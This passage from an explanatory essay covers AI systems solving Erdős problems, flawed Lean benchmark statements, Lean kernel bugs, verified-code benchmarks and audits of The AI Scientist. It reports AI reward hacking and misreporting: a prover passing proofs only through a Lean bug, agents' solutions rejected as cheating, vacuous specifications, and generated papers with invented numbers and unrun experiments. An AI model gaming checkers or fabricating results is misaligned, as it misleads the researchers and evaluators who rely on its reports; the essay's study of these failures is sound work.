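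Nine of the 13 solutions that answered the intended question were not new. In five cases, Aletheia found the answer in the existing literature. In the other four, it worked out a solution, and people later found an earlier one. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its writers seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign of copying. But a model can absorb a proof during training and reproduce it without credit, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

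Searching the literature and working out what Erdős meant took longer than finding errors. At one stage the team counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched, again when they showed the results privately to other experts, and again after they published, leaving four. None of the reductions came from an error in the mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey from July, still splits the 13 into five new and eight old, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The team's experts thought that none of the four remaining solutions deserved its own research paper and that some were at the level of student exercises.

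### Would Lean have helped?

Feng and colleagues give two reasons for working in prose. Little of the research literature exists in Lean, so a model that has to write Lean can use fewer known results. An expert would also still need to decide whether each formal statement matched the question. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Barreto recounts that he pushed for autoformalization but his colleagues turned it down because of the effort of checking the statements. In the same thread, Joseph Myers argued that Lean could have separated the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones, but not shown whether those 63 were interesting.

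Myers is right. A perfect checker would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs, but the team would still have had to sort through the 63 correct ones, 59 of which were already known or missed the point of the problem.

Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot help with misread problems at all. That seems too strong. A model working in prose can choose its own reading of an ambiguous term, while a model working in Lean has to prove the statement it is given. An expert still has to settle the conventions when writing the formal statement, but only once, and every later attempt has to follow them.

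### Problem 707: a forgotten counterexample

The problems that people did take to Lean support this. Problem 707 concerns Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. A perfect difference set modulo v is stricter, because every nonzero remainder modulo v must be the difference of exactly one pair. The set {0, 1, 3} works for v = 7, since its differences in both directions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 modulo 7. Erdős offered $1,000 for settling whether every finite Sidon set is contained in a perfect difference set.

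In 2025 Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found a counterexample to Erdős problem 707 without AI. While writing it up, they discovered that Marshall Hall had published another one in 1947, before Erdős asked the question. People had cited Hall's paper since, but everyone had forgotten the counterexample. Alexeev and Mixon decided that a problem with this history needed a formal proof. Neither knew Lean, so ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the proof's thousands of lines of code. They said they would not have trusted ChatGPT's work in any other form, according to *Erdos 707* (Xu, 2025), another thread on the Lean forum.

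Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public library of open problems written in Lean, already had a formal statement of the problem, but it was subtly wrong because it allowed v to be 0. In Lean, arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary arithmetic on the integers, so infinite sets of integers could also count as perfect difference sets, and every finite Sidon set extends to one of those. The library's version was therefore true, although the answer to Erdős's question is no. If an AI had proved the library's version, Lean's kernel would have accepted the proof even though it gave the wrong answer to Erdős's question.

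### Problem 124: a missing hypothesis

In late November 2025, Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, the startup Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean. It returned a complete proof within hours. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev announced that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

Take a few whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3, such that the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases d is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. For 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, with one copy of 1 for each base.

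Put this way, the answer follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Suppose a list of whole numbers in increasing order starts with 1, and each later entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it. Then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list, each used at most once. Let a be any later entry in the list of powers. For each base d, the entries before a include every power of d below a, and these add up to at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). Since the numbers 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1, the entries before a sum to at least a − 1, as the criterion requires.

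Erdős probably meant a harder problem. A 1996 paper he wrote with three colleagues excludes the smallest powers, including 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without 1, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts with 3, and the argument fails at the first step. Erdős left these conditions out of two problem collections in 1997, and the site had included that version. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Tao said that the missing hypothesis made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle.

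Bloom confirmed on the Lean forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. He also said that it was at the level of a competition problem and did not appear to help with the harder version. The problem had been open for almost 30 years, but Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried it, and he had not tried it himself before adding it to the site.

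Before Bloom replied, Kevin Buzzard asked in the same thread for someone to check the statement and search the literature "before everyone goes crazy". Nobody asked for a referee to read the proof. This differs from the Gemini study, where most of the graded solutions contained serious mathematical errors.

### Problem 728: apparently new

On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced an AI solution to problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto and his friend Liam Price kept trying. By January 4 they had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another, and Barreto used Aristotle to produce a Lean proof.

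It was unclear at first whether they had solved the intended version. After another exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro, a second run of Aristotle on January 6 gave a formal proof that the forum accepted as a full solution. The user KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none for this one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls #728 the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

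Calling the result "new" needs some qualification, because Barreto himself stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. The same two AI systems also produced a formally checked solution to problem 397, which turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records. Lean accepted both proofs, but people had to find out which result was new.

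### Nine Lean proofs from 353 attempts

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team ran what was effectively the Lean counterpart of the Gemini study. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted the 353 open Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures and settled nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and running Lean, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

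This time no mathematician had to weed out wrong proofs, but the question remained whether the proved statements matched what Erdős meant. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent had clearly resolved four. The answer to a fifth depends on which kind of density Erdős had in mind. For the last two, the agent had proved only some parts of the problem or a variant of it.

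The errors that reached human readers are a fairer comparison between the two studies than their success rates. In the prose study, 137 of the 200 graded solutions had fatal mathematical flaws, compared with none of the nine in the Lean study. The success rates, 9 out of 353 for the Lean agent and 13 out of 700 for Aletheia, aren't comparable because the Lean agent came five months later and attempted only problems that someone had managed to formalize, while Aletheia's 13 include five answers that it found in the literature.

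### Declining to read prose

Expert readers can still check an AI proof well when the result is important enough. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper and judged it correct. On June 26 Alexeev, who by then worked at OpenAI, announced a complete formalization that confirmed their judgment. OpenAI's model Sol had written its 1.2 million lines in three weeks.

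But few results will get nine such readers. Bloom told Quanta that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

Buzzard has stopped reading informal mathematics by AI. He explains why in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a July 20 post on his Xena Project blog. Nine days earlier, a colleague had sent him a 12-page counterexample by Sol to a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck. In any finite group with n elements, combining an element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same is true of group schemes, which are a counterpart of groups in algebraic geometry. Buzzard replied at once that he did not read such work and asked for a version in Lean.

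Four hours later, Buzzard had a 1,076-line Lean proof from Anthropic's model Fable. In less than five minutes, he skimmed it for malicious code, confirmed that the theorem used only Mathlib's definitions and asserted that a counterexample exists, and compiled it. He then knew that a group scheme of order 4 breaks the rule. The check was quick partly because Mathlib already had the definitions and Buzzard knows the subject well.

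His caution about prose is reasonable. Shortly before this, he had asked Fable and ChatGPT to write an exposition of a related theory, and he read it without noticing that one claim was false. A day after he sent the document to a company, its formalization tool found an explicit counterexample.

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from a single unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that all three withdrawn proofs were among those without Lean proofs. This fits the pattern but is weak evidence on its own. Since 58% of the results lacked a Lean proof, three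 picked at random would all lack one about one time in five.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had long objected to using his site as a benchmark, because many of its problems are obscure and easy. He has since worked with the research group Epoch AI to build a harder benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. These criteria sensibly guard against the failures that Lean cannot catch, since a problem that many specialists have studied is less likely to have a forgotten solution or a loophole in its wording. Formal Conjectures supplied 50 of the formal statements. Epoch AI produced the other 18 by autoformalization, and Bloom reviewed each of them.

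A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and Comparator checks the result. In September Adamczewski and Bloom reported scores for five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. Astra also disproved a third, but that attempt cost $405, which was over the limit. Its other 65 attempts produced no accepted proof, so no mathematician had to spend time on them.

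The conjecture that went over budget, problem 1 on Bloom's list, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which different subsets always have different sums. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ are an example. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that no such fraction exists. Bloom has since reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which he finds more natural, but he and Adamczewski say mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of these proofs.

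The Lean requirement may also make the scores understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to formalize it, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib lacks. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled five of the 68 in all, using more than $220,000 of computing.

The total has risen quickly since then. On October 29, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. That figure counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and OpenAI's October release accounts for many of them. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber before August.

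## When the statement given to the checker is wrong

Errors like the missing hypothesis in Erdős problem 124 are not rare. Researchers have audited thousands of formal statements in benchmarks for theorem-proving models, and they found faulty ones in every benchmark they examined. Some of the faulty statements are false, and others are much easier to prove than the problems they are meant to represent. Verified software has the same weakness, since an AI can prove that a program meets a specification that leaves out most of what the program is supposed to do.

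### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

A theorem-proving benchmark pairs each problem in English with a formal statement in Lean, and a model scores a point for every formal statement it proves. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five of these benchmarks. The largest is FormalMath, with 5,560 problems ranging from school olympiads to undergraduate courses. The others are miniF2F (488 competition problems), ProofNet (371 textbook exercises), ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials) and CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems). Several circulate in more than one corrected or converted version, so the audit covered 13 versions and 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates.

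The team wrote programs that scan Lean statements for known hazards. When a statement divides by x, one program tries to prove that x cannot be zero there and reports a finding if it can't. Others search for counterexamples or for hypotheses that contradict one another. The scan produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which have a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample.

Neither figure is an error rate. Most of the 4,833 are warnings, and many are harmless. A language model reviewed the warnings on ProverBench and dismissed about a third as false alarms. The 398 are more reliable, but 208 of them come from ProverBench, apparently because its files contain 199 axioms, which a model can cite instead of proving anything. Such axioms are a serious fault in a benchmark, though a single bad habit could have produced all 199. In FormalMath, the scan certified 141 faults among the 5,560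 problems.

The real number of bad statements is much higher, because an automatic scan like this cannot check whether the Lean means the same as the English. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the two by hand for all 488 problems in miniF2F and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were unprovable as written, and many more were simpler than the originals. The scan certified at most 13 faults in any version of the same benchmark, and it certified eight in each of the two versions that Ospanov and colleagues had corrected.

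### How a statement goes wrong

One CombiBench problem comes from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad. Every two of 997 points in the plane are joined by a line segment, and the midpoint of each segment is colored red. The task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 are the same point, that point is the only red one. The statement was therefore false, and no model could have proved it until someone added the missing condition.

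A missing hypothesis can also be harmless, but recognizing this takes some mathematics. The main example in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* is an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W, the student must find a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and that T maps onto its whole range. ProofNet's Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call essential to the result.

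The Lean statement is true, and slightly more general than the textbook's. In any vector space, the null space of T has a complement, a subspace U such that every vector v can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a vector in the null space and a vector u in U. T sends the first part to zero, so T(v) = T(u), and U has both required properties. In infinite dimensions this argument needs the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. The translation is still not faithful, but this does not put a prover at a disadvantage.

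Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because they let a model get credit without solving the problem. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is vacuously true when A can never be true. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", an early Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period of the word. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period and no word can satisfy the condition. A model could derive a contradiction from it in a line or so and then conclude whatever the problem asks for. CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

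Zero causes the same trouble in a FormalMath problem about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, …. For every positive n, the terms whose index divides n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version also imposes the condition for n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, from which any conclusion can be proved.

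Errors caused by Lean's arithmetic conventions are harder to notice. Subtraction on natural numbers has to return a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. Mathlib also sets both 2/0 and the real square root of −1 to 0. These conventions are convenient in proofs, but someone who translates a formula symbol by symbol can change its meaning without any warning from Lean.

FormalMath problem 5164 was translated into Lean incorrectly. In the original problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains everything in M and at least one other number. This is easy on paper, because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, so N consists of M and the number 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where b² − 4b is 0 whenever b is less than 4.

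| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and Lean's version of N starts at 5. The Lean statement is false because 2 is in M but not in Lean's N. Lean's N is instead a subset of M.

A few problems were wrong before anyone translated them. ProverBench includes a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy that had two variables swapped in the source, so even a perfect translation would have preserved the mistake.

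### Scores that are too low and too high

An unprovable statement lowers every model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written, and repaired them by hand. Two small provers had solved none of the originals. After the repairs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

Formal statements that require less than the original problem raise provers' scores. A 1983 olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases when equality holds, but a common Lean version leaves out the second part. A 1981 problem requires the value of f(4, 1981) for a certain function f, but its Lean version requires only a rule for getting from one value of f to the next. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues switched from ProofNet to a copy in which people had repaired such statements, the provers' scores fell. A benchmark can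 contain both kinds of fault, and their effects may partly cancel, leaving a score that looks reasonable.

Ospanov and colleagues measured the inflation on miniF2F. One model translated each English problem into Lean, a second tried to prove the translation, and people compared what the second model had proved with the original competition problem. On the test half, the best pair of models solved 77.5% of problems if every accepted proof counted, but 49.2% if proofs of drastically simplified problems were excluded. On the corrected benchmark, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, so most of the gap came from the benchmark's own statements.

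Using another AI to check translations did not work well in these studies. An automated judge passed about 97% of the translations by a model named Herald, while people who knew Lean passed about 66%. GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem and raised too many false alarms when Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked it to look for six types of fault in 92 problems with known answers. It caught 91% of the faults, but only about a quarter of its alarms were correct. That is good enough to decide what a person should read first, and newer models may do better.

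An AI translating a proof may also quietly repair the argument, as the toy polynomial in the Navier–Stokes critique illustrated. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this with 2,637 small edits to competition problems and their written solutions. In a solution of 2x + 3 = 17, for example, they might change the intermediate step 2x = 14 to 2x = 16. A faithful translation would carry over the false step, and Lean would reject it. The seven models mostly failed to carry the edits over, and often restored the original. This is not surprising, since four of the seven were provers trained to find proofs.

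### Bugs in the checking software

Bugs in Lean are much rarer than faults in statements, but they are among the backdoors that Tao warned a model trained on accepted proofs may find. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced at least three proofs, one for miniF2F and two for a benchmark of university competition problems, that passed only because of a bug in Lean. Lean reported no error, although the kernel had never checked the theorems. Three proofs are too few to show that the model learned to exploit the bug during training, and it may have done so by chance. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise evaluators to use patched versions, inspect the list of axioms and apply the strictest available checks during training too, so that a model is never rewarded for an invalid proof. The later Comparator tool enforces much of this automatically.

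In the summer of 2026, people began finding bugs in the kernel with the help of strong models. According to Lean (2026), version 4.32.1, released on July 22, fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was not vulnerable.

The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture, which is still open, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean with no "sorry" in it. It depended on a missing check in the kernel, and Lean (2026) warned in its notes for version 4.32.2 that the bug could get past Comparator too.

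A copy of the independent kernel nanoda that was a week out of date also accepted the disproof. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Leonardo de Moura's explanation that nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and the false proof used both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official bug because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel.

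Independent kernels helped, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof, but they were less independent than they looked. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug. The exploit is now a public test, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which runs against the official kernel and alternatives to it.

The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September exploited a bug outside the kernel. Trail of Bits found that a function for cutting a piece out of a text had two inconsistent versions. Given an extremely distant starting position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Using both, one could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that prove anything. The proof needed an extra axiom stating that the compiler can be trusted. "#print axioms" listed this axiom, so anyone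 who followed the official guidance would have noticed it.

### How often AI can write verified code

Most AI-written verified code uses one of three languages. In Dafny, a programmer writes the code together with conditions that its inputs and outputs must satisfy, and an automatic solver looks for a proof, often using hints in the code. Verus does the same for programs in Rust. In Lean, the programmer or an AI writes the proof.

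*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in the three languages. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for writing code and a proof from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in English. One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers given as lists of digits. The specification requires the output to be a list of zeros and ones whose value is the sum of the two inputs. The model is given no worked solution. It writes the code and the proof, gets back any error messages, and usually has five attempts. A separate filter checks for known tricks, such as leaving a "sorry" in the proof.

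Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The Lean rate is low partly because Dafny's solver does some of the proving for the model. The tasks also differ, since well over half of the usable Lean tasks come from a source with no counterpart in the other two languages. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that a handful of specifications had trivial solutions.

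Progress since then is easiest to follow on DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs that lack the hints the solver needs. The best model in the original study solved about 68%. Bursuc and colleagues reported 96% a year later. A 2026 thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, points out that this figure counts every program that at least one model solved, and that the best single model reached about 89%. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reported 92.7% for a system that keeps repairing its code until Dafny accepts it. In October, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reported that training with feedback from the verifier raised a model's score from 66.1% to 93.5%. The same training raised its score on another benchmark, SWE-Proof, from 56.3% to 100%.

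Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converts 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications among them. One specification for a banking ledger, for example, requires that opening a new account gives it a balance of zero. The agent has 90 minutes to write all the functions in a project and prove all the specifications. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left to prove. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these figures are probably out of date.

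Vero's grader rejected 14% of that agent's remaining specifications as cheating. In a few honest solutions, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct. The specifications allowed this because they had no speed requirement.

### Proofs of almost nothing

A high acceptance rate is little evidence that programs are correct if their specifications are weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) rebuilt a published system that writes Dafny code and converts it to Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a Dafny specification that describes the output. For these programs, Dafny had established that the code was well formed and would finish running, but not that its output was correct. The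 prompt, copied from the published system, contained example tests but no postcondition. Dafny assumes during verification that such tests pass, and checks them only when the program runs.

Vempaty and colleagues emphasize that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. That figure is a bit unfair to the system because, as they acknowledge, a postcondition written directly into the code can be perfectly good. The 5.3% of programs with any postcondition is a better measure, though still a poor result.

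A postcondition can also be present but too weak. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. Dafny will verify a function that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures, though errors in the tests or in the system's conversion of programs to Rust could also contribute.

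### Two bugs around a verified compression library

The Lean version of zlib is a better case, because its main specification is strong. According to de Moura, Kim Morrison of Lean FRO ran the experiment with Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. Claude first ran the original library's tests on its Lean version, then proved the round-trip theorem, which says that decompression recovers the original data.

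The first version of the theorem covered only data smaller than one gigabyte, although the compression format has no such limit. Claude had built the proof around a fixed maximum number of computation steps, which was enough for data under that size. By June, according to Lean FRO, the user could instead choose the maximum output size, and the theorem held for any data within it. The original limit was stated in the theorem, so anyone reading it could see what the proof left out.

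In the fuzzing experiment described on kirancodes.me, the blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent, also Claude, would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found two bugs, and a single 156-byte ZIP file can trigger either one.

A ZIP file contains a central directory, which records the compressed size of each file in the archive. The library's archive reader passed that number to the function that reads the file without checking it against the file's actual length. If the directory of a tiny archive lists a size of several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. The "unzip" program checks the size first. This bug was in unverified code, since nobody had proved anything about the archive reader.

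The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra bytes for bookkeeping. But 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads up to n bytes into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. This affected every Lean program, verified or not, that could be made to request such a size. The blogger reported the bug, and a developer proposed a fix.

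The round-trip theorem could not have prevented either bug even if it had covered the archive reader, because it applies only to data that the library itself has compressed, not to a file made by an attacker. The library lacked a specification for hostile input, such as a requirement that the reader never request more bytes than the file contains. That requirement would have stopped both attacks on this library, but other programs would still have been exposed to the runtime bug.

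The library's own code had no memory errors partly because Lean, as a programming language, rules out many such errors even without a theorem about compression. In an older study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, testers similarly found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes.

### Locating a fault and ruling it out

Each of these failures came from a fault in a definite place, such as a condition that allowed 0 or a function in Lean's runtime. Once someone had found the fault, a small change could rule it out for every later proof, and often the same change works for a whole class of faults. Lean has a keyword that displays an unproved statement without letting anyone cite it as a fact, which would prevent the axiom problem in ProverBench. Vempaty and colleagues' test for a missing postcondition takes less than a hundredth of a second per component.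 Another benchmark, VeriContest, checks for weak postconditions by running them on answers known to be wrong. For example, testing the bad specification above with the answer 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would expose it at once.

Vero goes furthest by letting agents report faults formally, so an agent that fails can show when the task was at fault. An agent can submit a Lean proof that no program satisfies a specification, that several specifications contradict one another, or that the reference code violates its own specification. Ye and colleagues found several errors this way that human reviewers had missed, and the proofs, some with counterexamples, helped them make the corrections.

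It catches only specifications that no program can meet or that the reference code violates. A specification that a program can meet, but that does not describe what anyone wanted, passes every formal test, so Ye and colleagues still reviewed all their specifications by hand.

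## The AI Scientist and similar systems under audit

Most machine-learning papers have no checker. The best-known system for writing them automatically is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop in 2025. But researchers who compared papers by The AI Scientist and similar systems with the underlying code and logs found invented numbers, undisclosed changes of dataset, and descriptions of experiments that were never run.

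### From idea to automated review

The first version of *The AI Scientist*, from August 2024, needs a template from its user (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The template is a small working experiment, such as a program that trains a language model on Shakespeare's works in a few minutes. A language model proposes changes to the experiment and rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and drops any ideas that seem too close to published work. A coding assistant named Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments. If one crashes or takes too long, Aider gets the error message and up to four more attempts.

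Aider takes lab-journal-style notes after each experiment and writes a script to draw the figures. It then fills in a blank conference paper template section by section from the notes and figures, with instructions to use only real results and citations. An automated reviewer based on GPT-4o then reads the text of the finished PDF, scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. The whole process cost less than $15 per paper.

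*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) introduced a version that needs no template. The system writes its own code and explores many variants of an experiment in a search tree. Each node holds one variant's code, results and any error messages, and the system repeatedly chooses nodes to debug or improve. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to run, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. After each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next.

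### One acceptance out of three

In 2025 the team tested the second version on human reviewers by submitting three of its papers, with the organizers' consent, to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three, about a training technique that had not worked as hoped, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, higher than 55% of the human-written papers, according to Sakana AI. The team withdrew it as planned, and the organizers said they would otherwise very likely have accepted it. The other two papers did not qualify for acceptance.

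Lu, Lu and colleagues gave the full account in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, March 2026), and they are fairly open about the system's limits. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The common failures they list include naive ideas, incorrect implementations, a lack of rigor, duplicated figures, and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations.

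People also selected which of the system's outputs went forward. Nobody edited the papers, but the team picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and one criterion for submission was that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find those three among the rest. Because people had already done part of an audit before submission, the acceptance is weak evidence of the quality of the system's typical paper.

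The *Nature* article also describes a newer automated reviewer, which matches human reviewers on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The automated reviewer scored 66% on ICLR papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same submissions. But the automated reviewer's false-positive rate, the share of rejected papers that it would have accepted, was 52%, compared with 17% for the human reviewers.

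The automated reviewer also receives only the PDF. Lu and colleagues report that newer models write better papers, but they measure quality by the reviewer's scores, which invented results could raise as easily as real ones.

### Twelve ideas and seven papers

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of the AI Scientist themselves. Their template trained a simple film-recommendation algorithm, and they asked for ways to make recommender systems use less energy. They supplied two starting ideas, and the AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, added ten.

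The system classified all 12 ideas as novel. Several were well known, including micro-batching, a technique for training models. Semantic Scholar already listed papers on one of the two starting ideas, e-fold cross-validation, under that exact name. Beel and colleagues suspect that the system matches keywords without analyzing how the papers relate to its idea.

Five of the 12 experiments never ran, because the system could not fix its own coding errors and often cycled through the same faulty versions. Some of those that did run gave misleading results, most clearly the e-fold experiment. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into k parts and trains a model k times, each time testing it on a different part. The e-fold method saves energy by choosing a smaller number of rounds, e. The experiment was meant to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the system left e at 2 throughout, never re-ran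 the k-fold baseline, and presented e-fold as the better performer. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because e-fold can save energy but cannot outperform k-fold.

Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper drew a bad conclusion from numbers that may well have been real. It claimed an energy-efficient algorithm partly because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, and it did not discuss the increase in memory use.

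The built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. It gave sensible reasons, such as the use of a single small dataset, but missed all the most serious faults. The rejections may not mean much, since it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. This was a small test with one dataset and a model from May 2024, and Beel and colleagues expected later systems to do far better.

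### Four faults on an invented task

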